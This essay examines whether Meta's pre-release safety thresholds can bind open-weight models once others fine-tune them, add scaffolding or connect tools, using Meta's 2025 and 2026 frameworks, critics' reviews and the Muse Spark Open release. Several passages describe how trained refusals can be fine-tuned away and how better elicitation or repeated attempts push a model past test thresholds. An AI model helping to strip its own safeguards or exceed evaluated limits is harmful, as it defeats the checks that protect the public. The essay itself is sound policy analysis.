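# Can a safety framework bind open-weight models? The argument from modification after release

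## Meta's 2025 framework and what changes when weights are released

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer states which severe risks it will test its models for and what it will do at each level of risk. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. In February 2025 Meta, which has long published open-weight models, introduced a safety framework that covers them. Under its *Frontier AI Framework* (Meta, 2025), the company sorts its most advanced models into three risk categories before release and releases only those in the lowest. Critics respond that other people can then train a released model further, build software around it or connect it to tools, and so raise its abilities above anything Meta measured. This raises the question of whether an assessment made before release can bind a model that others go on changing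 afterwards.

### Why Meta wrote a framework

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies including Meta agreed to the voluntary pledges in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a framework for severe risks before the next summit, which France hosted in Paris in February 2025. Meta's framework is dated 3 February, about a week before the summit.

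Under the Seoul pledges, each company's framework was to set thresholds of intolerable risk and explain how the company would keep its models below them. The company was to continue developing or deploying a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards stayed below the thresholds, and in the extreme case it was not to develop or deploy the model at all. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines thresholds in its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) as "predefined notions of risk that indicate when additional action is warranted". The Seoul text mentions model weights twice, both times in reference to protecting unreleased weights, and has no separate provision for weights that a company releases.

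METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared the twelve frameworks that existed by March 2025. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that eleven of them include measures to keep unauthorised people away from the weights. Meta's framework is among the eleven, but it protects the weights only until Meta decides to publish them, and it says that Meta intends to keep releasing models openly. *Our Approach to Frontier AI*, the post in which Meta announced the framework, cites the Seoul commitment and defends open release, arguing that free access to costly technology widens competition and that outside researchers can check Meta's own findings about risk.

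### How Meta reaches a verdict

Meta begins with the disasters it wants to prevent and works back to the abilities a model would need to help cause them. Its reason is that the same ability can serve good and bad ends, and that abilities change faster than the outcomes people fear. An outcome enters the framework only if it passes four tests:

- It is plausible, meaning that Meta can trace a causal path to it and simulate at least one scenario along that path.
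- It is catastrophic in scale.
- It is "net new": existing tools and resources do not already allow it at that scale, at that cost or for that kind of attacker.
- Its effects are immediate, or inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

Six outcomes met these tests in 2025. Three concern cybersecurity: a fully automated break-in at a company with good defences; the automated discovery and exploitation of unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can fix them; and fraud large enough to do widespread economic damage. The other three concern chemical and biological weapons: known weapons of medium impact becoming available to people with little or moderate skill; high-impact biological weapons becoming available to skilled groups; and biological weapons with novel properties.

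For each outcome, Meta wrote one or more threat scenarios describing how a particular kind of attacker might use a model to cause it. In the scenario for software flaws, an AI system finds and exploits vulnerabilities that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find, and does so quickly or for far less than black-market prices. Each scenario comes with enabling capabilities, which a model must have before the scenario is possible. For software flaws, the example is reliably finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in large, real codebases. A scenario may cover only some essential steps toward the outcome, because Meta reasons that if the model cannot get an attacker through those steps, the attacker cannot cause the outcome.

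Meta then tests the model in stages. Before or during training, it picks a reference class of comparable models, its own and other companies', against which to track the new one. It runs the first tests on an early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. Meta calls this round an "absence validation test" because it checks that the enabling capabilities are missing. If they are, training continues and the testers keep monitoring the model. If they are present, the testers investigate further. They may bring in red teams, people who try to get harmful help from the model, or run uplift studies. These studies measure uplift, the amount by which a model improves a person's ability to do a task, by comparing people who have the model with a control group who have only existing resources, which for Meta include textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. Meta has no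 fixed set of tests, and it prepares the test copy to account for software and tools an attacker might add.

People make the final release decision without relying on a score alone. After Meta applies its safeguards, the research and product teams review the remaining risk, with reviewers from other disciplines as needed. A leadership team then approves the release, asks for more testing or requires further safeguards. For any model below the critical threshold, Meta also weighs the expected benefits.

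| Risk threshold | Condition in the 2025 framework | Action | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable at least one threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate that risk in the planned deployment | Stop development | A small number of experts |
| High | The model gives significant uplift towards a threat scenario but does not enable any scenario | Do not release | A core research team |
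| Moderate | The model would not give significant uplift towards a threat scenario | Release | Depends on the release strategy |

Meta can lower a rating of critical or high. A model rated high stays inside the company while staff try to reduce its risk to moderate, and it can be released if they succeed. If a model is rated critical, Meta pauses and looks for other barriers that could keep the threat scenario from ending in disaster. If it finds one, it adds a new threat scenario to the framework, repeats the assessment, and can lower the rating to high. The rating therefore covers the model together with its safeguards and the planned manner of release.

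Meta's risk categories depend mainly on two phrases, "uniquely enables" and "significant uplift". Meta says a model "uniquely enables" a scenario if it is an essential controlling factor, meaning the scenario would not occur without that particular model. This test is strict, because a model does not meet it if there is another route to the same result. "Significant uplift" is looser, because the model only has to greatly improve performance on key tasks an attacker needs, without enabling the whole scenario. Meta does not specify how large an improvement counts as significant, and it concedes in a footnote that testing methods are still too immature to yield "definitive quantitative metrics for uplift". Instead, experts, including outside experts where Meta thinks it appropriate, form a judgement, and senior staff approve it. Outsiders therefore have no number they could use to check whether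 Meta put a model in the right category.

The wording also leaves it unclear how to classify a new Meta model that could enable an attacker to carry out a threat scenario when a competitor's model could too. Meta's model is not critical, because it does not *uniquely* enable the scenario, but on a literal reading it is not high either, because it does enable it. If the control group in an uplift study already has the competitor's model, the measured uplift may be small, which points towards a moderate rating and release. Meta may well have meant something stricter, but the classification depends partly on which models other companies have already made available.

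### What a developer gives up with the weights

A closed model stays on computers the developer controls. Users send it requests through a chat page or an API, which lets other programs use the model, but they never get a copy of the model. The developer therefore keeps several kinds of control over the model and can promise in a policy document to use them.

A developer that hosts its own model can monitor requests, notice when an account keeps asking about a dangerous subject, and ban that account. It can run filters, which are separate programs that block harmful questions before they reach the model and harmful answers before they reach the user. If someone finds a way past the safeguards, the developer can patch the model or the filters for every user at once. If all these measures fail, it can withdraw the model. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, as revised in April 2026, lists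 classifiers, rate limits, identity controls and logging among such measures. Developers combine them because each one sometimes fails. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), from a panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this approach defence in depth, with safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards.

Meta loses most of its safeguards once a user downloads a model's weights. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* defines an open-weight model as a file that anyone with enough computing power can run, adapt and pass on, and that nobody can recall. When a user runs a copy on their own machine, Meta cannot see what they type, has no account to ban, and cannot add a filter that they can't remove. It can publish a corrected version, but users can keep the old one. Companies that host open-weight models for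 paying customers may run filters and watch for abuse, but those companies control the safeguards, and users can avoid them by downloading the file. Meta can also forbid uses in its licence, but it has no technical means of enforcing the terms on users' own machines.

Meta's 2025 framework gives four examples of safeguards, which are fine-tuning the model to behave safely, filtering for misuse, screening users against sanctions lists and by location, and staging the release so that others can prepare. Only the safety fine-tuning is part of the released weights. Staging happens before general release, and screening can at best control who gets the first copy. The framework lists better methods of "post-release monitoring of open source AI models" as a subject for future research.

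The safeguards that survive release are those the developer has trained into the weights, chiefly the model's habit of refusing harmful requests. Meta relied on such training in its most recent open release, Muse Spark Open, whose weights it published in October 2026. Its engineers explained in PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) that this version had received additional safety training because it would have to resist misuse without the guardrails of a surrounding system. Whether that training lasts depends on how people can modify the weights.

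### Fine-tuning, scaffolding and tools

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. For example, a museum could train an open-weight model on a few thousand of its catalogue entries so that the model drafts new ones in the house format. This changes the weights, usually with far less data and computing than the original training took. Meta encourages fine-tuning, and its PyTorch team had a package for fine-tuning Muse Spark Open ready on the day of release.

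Scaffolding is software around a model that lets it plan, retry, keep notes and act over many steps instead of giving a single reply, without changing its weights. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes running the model inside the company's coding agent, Muse Code, to work on Ice Cubes, an open-source app for the social network Mastodon. The system fixed bugs, added features and built the finished app, all on local hardware. Without scaffolding, the model might have suggested the right code, but someone else would have had to insert it, run the build and report any errors back.

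Tools are other programs or devices that a model can operate. In Meta's second demonstration, the model used DaVinci Resolve, a video editor, to search footage frame by frame for the strongest moments and crop them to a vertical format. The model only had to be able to operate the editor. In practice, scaffolding and tools are used together, since the scaffold usually passes the model's commands to the tool and returns the results.

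None of this requires Meta's permission or a data centre. The full model has 816 billion parameters, and Meta reports that it runs on two Apple desktop computers.

### Exposing ability and adding it

Modification can make a model more dangerous in two different ways, though people on both sides of the debate often treat them as one.

Two models can both score zero on a chemistry exam for different reasons. One refuses every question because its developer trained it to, while the other tries and gets every answer wrong. If someone fine-tunes both to stop refusing, the first may do very well, because its weights already contained the chemistry knowledge. The second will still score zero. To raise its score, someone would have to add ability by training it on good chemistry material or connecting it to a reference work it can search.

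Scaffolding makes it harder to distinguish abilities a model already had from those added after release. A model that can retry and check its own work will finish tasks that it fails in a single attempt, even without further training. Whether that counts as a new ability depends on how hard the original testers tried to bring out the most the model could do. This effort is called elicitation, and it can include rewording the task, giving the model more attempts or building a decent scaffold. If elicitation was weak, an ability the model already had when it was tested will look, a few months later, as if outsiders had added it.

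The distinction between hidden and added ability affects what a developer can know before release. Meta can measure hidden ability by testing a copy of the model that does not refuse. Added ability depends on data, money and tools that other people will bring later, so Meta can only try some of the same modifications itself and estimate how far others would get. Its 2026 revision lists refusal-free fine-tuning and training for a specific dangerous domain as separate steps, and reserves the domain training for models whose weights it may release or whose users may fine-tune them.

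The effect of modifying a released model depends on whether outsiders remove its refusals or add ability. If they remove the refusals, they have defeated the model's safeguards, but Meta's capability rating remains valid unless it relied on those refusals. It would have relied on them if Meta first rated the model high and then lowered the rating to moderate after safety training. If outsiders add ability, even a careful test of the original model's full capability may no longer describe the modified model.

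## The argument that thresholds judged before release cannot bind

Critics began responding to Meta's framework within days of its publication, and the early responses dealt largely with its wording and with the lack of anyone to enforce it. The objection that later modification can undo Meta's verdict seldom appears whole in one place. Its parts come from several reviews of safety frameworks, some of them aimed at the industry in general. Put together, they make this argument:

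1. Meta's rating of a model depends on what its testers could get the model to do before release, with the methods and tools they had.
2. After release, other people can fine-tune the model, build scaffolding around it and give it tools, and some of these changes make it more capable.
3. Nobody can recall weights that others have already downloaded.
4. So a model that Meta rated moderate, even correctly, may later deserve a rating of high, and Meta cannot undo the release.

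### Where the premises come from

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five companies' frameworks, including Meta's. They argued that a test sets a lower bound on a model's ability but no upper bound, because a model may fail either from lack of skill or from weak elicitation. They write that several frameworks treat measured performance as the most that later use or fine-tuning could bring out. They do not say which ones, and most of their analysis concerns Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their specific correction to Meta is smaller. Meta writes that its thresholds prompt particular measures, and they add the condition that Meta's test results must first indicate that a model might have reached those thresholds.

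The idea that models improve after training dates back to at least 2023, when *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* used the term "post-training enhancements" for techniques that raise a model's performance after its initial development. The paper covers five kinds of enhancement, including tools and scaffolding. To compare gains in different domains, it converts each gain into the extra training compute needed to produce the same improvement.

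Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that better scaffolding can make a developer's safeguards inadequate even if the model stays the same. Writing for SaferAI, a research nonprofit, they scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Meta received 25% for explaining how it takes post-training enhancements into account, while half the companies received 0% and none received more than 50%. Meta also received 50% for matching its elicitation to what attackers might do, and 0% for the frequency of its tests, because it commits to no schedule. The scores measure written commitments, so Meta may test more than it promises. Stelling and colleagues rated its approach to modelling threats the best of the twelve.

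Few people dispute that a developer cannot recall open weights once people have downloaded them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's graded review of AI companies, describes a case involving a closed model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension on national security grounds. If Anthropic had published the weights, the order would have come too late for the copies people had already downloaded.

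### How much room the developer leaves

These premises show that Meta cannot guarantee its rating will stay true. Critics need a further premise to show that the rating cannot bind, because a developer can expect improvements by outsiders and leave a margin for them.

Suppose, as a simplification, that a single number captures a model's ability in some dangerous domain. Let *T* be the threshold, *C* the ability the developer measured and *M* its allowance for later gains. The developer releases the model only if:

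*C* + *M* < *T*

If outsiders then add a gain *G*, the model reaches the threshold when *C* + *G* is at least *T*. For a model that met the release condition, this can happen only if *G* is larger than *M*. If the threshold is 60, the measured ability is 40 and the allowance is 15, the developer releases the model, since 55 is below 60. A gain of 10 leaves the rating correct. A gain of 17 exceeds the allowance, but the model reaches only 57, which is below the threshold. A gain of 25 takes the model to 65 and makes the rating wrong.

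The allowance also has to cover anything the testers missed. If weak elicitation made a model capable of scoring 48 score only 40, a later gain of only 12 would bring it to the threshold. The developer fixes the allowance at release, but people can keep improving the model for as long as copies exist, so an allowance that is generous for one year of new tools may be too small for five.

Stelling and colleagues say that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly. They note that the first version of Anthropic's framework mentioned a quantitative safety buffer, and they mark down the later version for lacking the more detailed procedure that contained the buffer. Meta's 2025 framework states no safety margin. Its "significant uplift" standard may include one in practice if the reviewers are cautious, but outsiders cannot tell how large it is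 without a number.

The lack of a stated margin matters more because Meta's first round of tests looks for *all* the enabling capabilities in a threat scenario. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025), an advocacy group's commentary from the week the framework was published, objects that a model which helps with only one important step would escape the threshold. This slightly overstates the rule, since Meta uses the all-capabilities test to decide whether to investigate further and can order uplift studies on other grounds. Still, an outsider may be able to supply the missing capability. For automated fraud, Meta lists long-term planning, understanding of user interfaces and use of tools. If a model can plan well but cannot operate a web browser, a better scaffold may let it do so without any training.

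### What "bind" can mean

A threshold can bind a developer by forbidding a release. A rating of high does this in the 2025 framework, and outsiders cannot weaken the ban while the weights remain inside Meta. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against 'Closed' AI* reports that the company declined to publish Muse Spark's weights earlier in 2026, citing safety concerns, and later pledged to open a version. The argument from modification bears on such a ban only indirectly, by giving a reason to think that Meta may have released a model it should have withheld.

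The more direct threat to a ban on release is that Meta wrote the rule, applies it and can change it. In February 2025 the Center for AI Policy complained that nothing in the United States required Meta to keep its safety promises, and called for binding independent evaluations. That complaint has since lost some of its force, because California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues add that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. A company can also rewrite its framework before any violation occurs. The Future of Life Institute lists Meta among four companies that have weakened or voided their pledges to pause. In April 2026 Meta replaced "Do not release", its instruction for models rated high, with "Deploy with mitigations". The change is smaller than it looks, because the 2025 version already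 let Meta release such a model once it had reduced the risk to moderate.

A threshold also cannot limit what people do with an open-weight model after release, beyond whatever restraint the licence and the model's own training provide, because the misuse filters and location checks on Meta's 2025 list are not part of the file people download. In July 2025 the reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Meta a D overall and a D+ for its framework. The institute urged Meta to invest in tamper-resistant safeguards for open-weight models, which would be part of the file and are meant to survive attempts to train them away. SaferAI analysed the frameworks for that edition, so the D+ does not independently confirm SaferAI's criticism.

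Finally, a threshold could oblige the developer to act when the facts about a released model change. Meta could promise to retest a model when someone publishes a much better scaffold for it, to publish the result, to warn the companies that host the model, or to hold back its successor. None of these steps requires getting the weights back. The argument from modification therefore does not show that a framework cannot bind a developer in this way. Whether Meta's framework does so depends on its wording.

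### What Meta provided for in 2025

Meta anticipated part of the critics' case. It wrote that it designs its evaluations to account for how it will release a model, including how others might enhance the model's capabilities. It said it prepares the copy it tests to account for "the tools and scaffolding in the current ecosystem" that a particular attacker might use. It also said it considers whether the model could speed up AI research, since that would make further enhancement easier.

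The weak point is the word "current". Meta can withdraw a hosted model if next year's tools make it dangerous, so testing with this year's tools may be enough. A decision to release open weights has to hold for every later year, but the passage does not commit Meta to forecasting what tools will exist. It also mentions tools and scaffolding but not fine-tuning by outsiders. In the same place, Meta says it may consider an attacker's costs and access to computing power. This is reasonable in a risk assessment, but it could lead Meta to dismiss a modification that is expensive at release and cheap two years later.

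Meta's 2025 text also promised to check the robustness of safeguards, for example by trying to get past them with hostile prompts, only for models "not being considered for external release". Stelling and colleagues asked Meta to explain what proof it would require for models that might be released. Open-weight models need the check more, because attackers can work on their safeguards in private for as long as they like. Meta removed the restriction in 2026, and its revised text says it will consider adversaries who can change the behaviour of a released open-weight model through further training.

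Meta was much less definite about what happens after release. It said that observing models in use was "necessary" and would inform its view of whether its mitigations were adequate. But it had left better monitoring of open models to future research, so it was relying on information that it did not yet have a good way to collect. On retesting released models, Meta wrote only that it "may choose to reevaluate certain models in line with our revised Framework". This leaves the decision to Meta and ties retesting to a change in the framework rather than to a discovery about the model. Stelling and colleagues also observe that Meta's procedure for pausing development has no provision for withdrawing a model already in use, "likely reflecting their open-source release approach".

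In the 2026 revision, Meta goes further and commits to promptly updating a model's preparedness report, the public account of its risk assessment, when a change in circumstances materially alters the assessment. One of its examples is a major incident involving the model. This obliges Meta to publish in response to new facts, but Meta does not specify what else it must do if a released model turns out to be high risk.

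### An illustration with ten attempts

A numerical test in the April 2026 revision shows how a modest improvement could matter. Meta first screens a model with simple capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must exploit a security flaw to find hidden text. These challenges have one target, minimal defences and only a few steps. If the model scores below 75% in every category when given ten attempts at each challenge, Meta concludes that it does not exceed the moderate level for the two cyber-attack outcomes the screen covers.

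The figures below are hypothetical. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup>.

| Success per attempt | Success within ten attempts |
|---|---|
| 5% | 40% |
| 10% | 65% |
| 13% | 75% |
| 15% | 80% |
| 20% | 89% |

A model that succeeds on 10% of its attempts scores 65% and stays under the line. If someone later writes a scaffold that raises its success rate to 15%, the model scores 80% and crosses the line. A rise to 13% would have been just enough.

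The calculation assumes that all the challenges are equally hard for the model. If it always solved 15% of them and never solved the rest, extra attempts would not help and it would score 15%. Real sets of challenges fall somewhere between these cases, so the same gain will usually move the score by less than in the table. But an attacker can make more than ten attempts. A model that succeeds on 2% of attempts scores 18% with ten independent attempts and 87% with a hundred, with no change to its weights.

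If a model crosses the line before release, Meta must run harder tests, such as breaking into a defended network of several machines or exploiting a serious flaw in a large, real codebase, because crossing the line does not prove that the model is dangerous. Meta provisionally rates the model high and does not deploy it until those tests are complete. The rating stays high only if the model reliably succeeds on the harder tasks. The screen has some safety margin because its simple challenges are much easier than a catastrophic attack, though Meta does not say how large the margin is. For open weights, Meta also runs the screen after its own fine-tuning, so an outsider would have to improve on that fine-tuning to change the result.

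Suppose an outsider did raise a released model's score from 65% to 80%. Nobody would know how the modified model would do on the harder tests, because Meta had no need to run them. The moderate rating might still be right, but the evidence would no longer support it. The rule that delays deployment until the harder tests are complete would have no effect, since people would already have the weights.

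### Closed models change too

A defender can reply that this argument proves too much. People build scaffolds around closed models too, some developers sell access to fine-tuning, and thieves may steal the weights. If a rating made before release cannot bind an open-weight model, it is hard to see how one could bind a closed model.

The reply is correct about the first two premises, since tests of closed models also depend on the testers' effort and closed models also gain from new tools. But the developer of a closed model can still act when it learns that its rating was wrong. The mistake does harm until someone notices it, and the developer can then limit how long the harm lasts.

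Theft removes that difference, because the developer has no more control over a stolen copy than over a published one. A closed model's rating therefore holds only while the company keeps the weights secure. Under Meta's 2026 rules for chemical and biological risk, a model can be critical if it could meaningfully contribute to a threat scenario even before full deployment, including after someone has stolen the weights. A company can reduce the risk of theft, and a stolen copy may stay with a few people. But a company that publishes weights deliberately gives everyone that access, so it has to decide before release how much later improvement it will accept.

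## How Meta and other defenders of open release answer

Since April 2026, Meta's main answer has been that it can estimate how far others will improve a model by trying to improve it first. Defenders of open release also argue that a release should be judged only by the risk it adds beyond that of models people can already download, and that duties can continue after release or pass to whoever modifies the model. In October 2026 Meta had to apply its rules to two strong models, and it published the weights of Muse Spark Open but kept Muse Wonder closed.

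### Testing the modifications in advance

Under the April 2026 revision, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta must test more before it publishes weights than before it offers a hosted model. The main extra step is to train the model in a dangerous domain, in an "attempt to upper bound" what it could do. In biology, Meta could train a copy on relevant laboratory problems and then run the biological-risk tests on it. OpenAI ran this kind of test before it released its gpt-oss models in 2025.

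The test replaces much of the developer's guesswork about later gains with measurement. Suppose a model scores 40 as built and 52 after Meta's own training, and the threshold is 60. An outsider would have to beat Meta's result by 8 points to make the rating wrong, and few outsiders have Meta's data, staff or computing power.

Meta treats scaffolding in a similar way. Testers give the model a scaffold built for the task and a generous budget, then read the transcripts for failures that someone could easily fix. For cybersecurity, Meta tests the base model for internal use, adds scaffolding and tools for a hosted release, and adds fine-tuning for open weights. The same model could therefore rate moderate for hosted release and high for open release.

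The revision also changed the standard. A model now reaches the high threshold if it could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, which Meta defines as being a material factor in the outcome. This settles much of the earlier ambiguity about how to treat a model when competing models could do the same harm, since a model can be a material factor without being the only one.

Some evidence suggests that Meta applies the standard cautiously. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) covers a hosted model released in July. According to the report, the model solved 92.9% of the capture-the-flag challenges in the Cybench benchmark on the first attempt. On a harder benchmark, CyScenarioBench, it solved 0.5%, against 26% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Meta still concluded that it could not rule out a high cyber rating for the model before safeguards were applied.

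Critics can accept all this and still object to the word "attempt". Meta can show how far its own training got, but that doesn't rule out someone else getting further. It sets no minimum amount of data, computing or time for the domain training, and it still prepares its test copies for tools in the "current ecosystem". A team with specialist data that Meta lacks, or a scaffold written in 2028, could push the model's capabilities beyond Meta's estimate. Meta does promise to publish details of the time and resources it spent on elicitation, which would let outsiders judge whether the attempt was serious.

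Meta presumes that a model keeps its risk rating and has at least equivalent safeguards after a "non-material" change, such as light fine-tuning or a new tool. This rule appears to cover only Meta's own changes, not changes others make after release, because Meta defines Frontier AI as models that it is developing for deployment.

Meta's framework also lists new tools and agent scaffolding among the changes that may materially raise a model's capabilities, and Meta promises a new preparedness report when it releases a model with such changes. So Meta may have to publish a new report if it adds a powerful scaffold to its own model. If someone outside the company adds the same scaffold to the same weights, only Meta's general promise to update a report when circumstances change could apply, and Meta would first have to learn of the change.

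### Refusals that others can train away

Since April, Meta's framework has allowed it to deploy a model that it rated high, or even critical, after these tests, once it has validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate. For open-weight models, those safeguards are mostly refusals of harmful requests.

Meta's example of what it would accept for chemical and biological risk uses BioTIER, a set of requests for information that could support the development of biological weapons. The model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time under a typical set of adversarial attacks. A model could pass while giving unsafe answers to up to 60% of the requests under attack. Meta calls these figures illustrative and says it may raise them for riskier releases. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 97.7% on BioTIER, compared with the 80% minimum.

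Those scores describe the model as Meta ships it, but someone who has the weights can change the model instead of looking for a prompt that gets past its safeguards. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* reports that when the safeguards were removed from Meta's older Llama 3 models, compliance with dangerous biology requests rose dramatically, while the larger models kept their knowledge.

Refusals still stop people who download the official version and use it unchanged, as some of the low-skilled attackers in Meta's threat scenarios may do. But an attacker who doesn't know how to retrain a model can use a modified copy if somebody else has posted one.

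Meta promises a more relevant test for open releases, one that considers adversaries who can continue the model's training. Meta doesn't say what result would count as passing. If a model is rated high risk without its refusals, a strict reading of the framework requires evidence that the safeguards survive retraining, and without it Meta should withhold the weights.

### Comparing a release with what people already have

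Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out the marginal-risk argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what existing models and other resources already make possible. They argued that research on misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, had not adequately measured this added risk for open models.

This is a strong reply to the argument from modification, because outsiders can modify old models too. Let *B* be the ability of the best open-weight model already available, *N* the ability of the new one, and *G* the gain from modifying either. The ability that the release adds for an attacker is:

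(*N* + *G*) − (*B* + *G*) = *N* − *B*

The gain from modification cancels out when the new model is compared with the old one. If the new model scores 50, the old one scores 55, and fine-tuning adds 10 to each, the new model reaches 60 and the old one 65, so an attacker does better to start from the old model.

Meta reasoned this way in August 2026, when it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model and the first open model in the Muse series. Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B* is a copy of the model card, the document released with the model. In it, Meta reports that Glimmer roughly matched other models of its size in chemistry and biology and was weaker than larger open-weight models, so it was unlikely to materially enable new threats. Meta also tested Glimmer on the obstacles that hold back real attackers and again rated it moderate or lower. The framework did not formally require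 any of this, because Glimmer was too weak to count as Frontier AI.

For context, Meta included scores for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They are close to the scores Meta published a month earlier for Muse Spark 1.1, which it rated high for chemical and biological risk before safeguards. The tests cover scientific knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting.

| Test (% correct) | Muse Glimmer | Kimi K3 | Muse Spark 1.1 |
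|---|---|---|---|
| MBCT | 41.5 | 58.9 | 53.2 |
| HPCT | 52.3 | 59.6 | 61.9 |
| VCT | 37.0 | 48.0 | 52.0 |
| WMDP, biology | 86.5 | 89.1 | 89.0 |
| WMDP, chemistry | 75.2 | 84.2 | 87.0 |
| ProtocolQA | 80.2 | 81.9 | 88.0 |

Kimi K3 scores clearly higher than Muse Spark 1.1 on one test, matches it on another and trails by about two to six points on the rest. The scores come from separate documents, so the test conditions may have differed, and Meta's rating also draws on other evidence. Still, a defender can reasonably say that an attacker who wanted this kind of help did not have to wait for Meta's model.

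The cancellation fails if the new model is more capable than the old ones, or if modification helps it more. Meta calls Muse Spark Open "the most capable US open-weight model to date", which doesn't rule out stronger Chinese models. But Meta built it for long tasks with tools, so it may gain more from a good scaffold than an older model with the same exam scores.

Small improvements also add up. If five companies in turn each release a model 3 points better than the last, each can say it added little, but together they have added 15 points. A fixed threshold would stop this, while one that moves with the best available model never would. However, a company that observes a fixed threshold alone may only lose users to a competitor that doesn't.

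Meta's framework uses both a fixed and a moving baseline. Whether an outcome is "net new" is now measured against what attackers could do *without* general-purpose AI, so the existence of Kimi K3 does not remove an outcome from the framework's list. The baseline in uplift studies moves, because the control group may already have a competitor's model.

### Scrutiny and the spread of power

Some defenders think open release adds no risk and also has safety benefits. Meta repeats its 2025 argument that outsiders can check a model whose weights it publishes, and adds that these checks should improve risk evaluation in general. An outside laboratory can fine-tune open weights as an attacker would, which most closed developers do not allow with their models. It can also repeat the test years later on exactly the same model.

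eWeek reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in an August 2026 essay, "The Future is for Everyone", that advanced AI should be spread widely and not controlled by a small group of companies or governments, and contrasted Meta with rivals that sell controlled access. According to Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, he has also suggested that competitors keeping their most powerful models secret could be dangerous. On this view, a closed model also carries a risk that Meta's thresholds do not measure, since its owner may gain too much power over everyone else.

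Meta's case also rests partly on competition with China. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, expects open models to dominate and wants their development to stay centred in the United States. He expects Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open and regards foreign adoption as a good outcome. If people will build on open-weight models anyway, Meta would rather they use one with Meta's safety training.

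Critics object that outside scrutiny comes after release. If researchers discover in November that a model released in October is dangerous after fine-tuning, the finding can improve later release decisions but can't undo the October release. Meta could get much of the benefit of this scrutiny by giving the same researchers the weights under contract before release. Its own framework suggests considering a similar approach for models with strong cyber abilities, giving defenders access first.

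The argument about power is harder to answer with a risk threshold because it concerns a different harm, concentrated control. People who fear that harm may accept some additional risk of misuse to avoid it. But the argument applies most strongly to opening the strongest models, which Meta doesn't do. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) says the company's commitment to open weights blurred over the previous year as it mixed open and proprietary releases.

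### Duties that continue or pass to the modifier

A defender can also grant that a rating made before release may go out of date, but argue that regulation can continue after release. The developer can keep some duties, and anyone who substantially changes the model can take on others.

The European Union's AI Act works partly in this way. Kitson explains that Article 53 exempts genuinely open-source models from certain documentation duties, but only if they pose no systemic risk. Models that do pose one must meet all the requirements, whatever their licence. The Act presumes systemic risk when training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of the figure in Meta's definition of Frontier AI. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, observes that the exemption ends at exactly the point where models count as frontier models.

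Developers of models with systemic risk have duties under the EU AI Act that include evaluating the model, reducing the risks and reporting serious incidents. The European Commission can demand assessments before release and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Meta refused to sign the EU's code for complying with these rules, but the Act still applies to it. Muse Spark Open might not qualify for the open-source exemption even without systemic risk, because its licence restricts commercial use.

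The Commission also set a rough threshold for modifiers in its July 2025 guidelines. A company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider with its own duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. This spares small firms that adapt a model for their customers, but it also misses most of the modifications that worry critics.

Suppose a model took 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train and, like Muse Spark Open, uses 42 billion of its parameters at a time. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, or fragment of text. Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens would then take about 2.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations. The line, at about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, is more than 100,000 times higher. Someone could remove the model's refusals, or train it intensively in a narrow field, and stay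 far below the line.

A lower threshold would cover many harmless modifiers and still would not stop anyone willing to break the law. Duties after release are more useful against companies that regulators can find. Meta names seven companies that host Muse Spark Open, including Baseten and Together AI, and a regulator could require them to filter requests or stop serving a dangerous modified version. Meta itself mostly advises developers. On the Glimmer card, it tells them to run their own safety tests and recommends extra guardrails.

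### Muse Spark Open and Muse Wonder

Meta published Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026. In the announcement, Meta wrote that it had evaluated the model for the most severe risks, that the model met the thresholds for release, and that the results showed strong safeguards in the risk categories it measured. It referred readers to the model card and to a full evaluation report that would be available "soon" for details. The announcement contains no scores for fine-tuned versions and does not describe any domain training.

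Meta therefore made an irreversible decision before publishing the full evidence behind it. The April framework allows this, since it requires a preparedness report only "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment". But the critics' case depends on information that such a report should contain, especially how dangerous the model became when Meta trained it to be dangerous.

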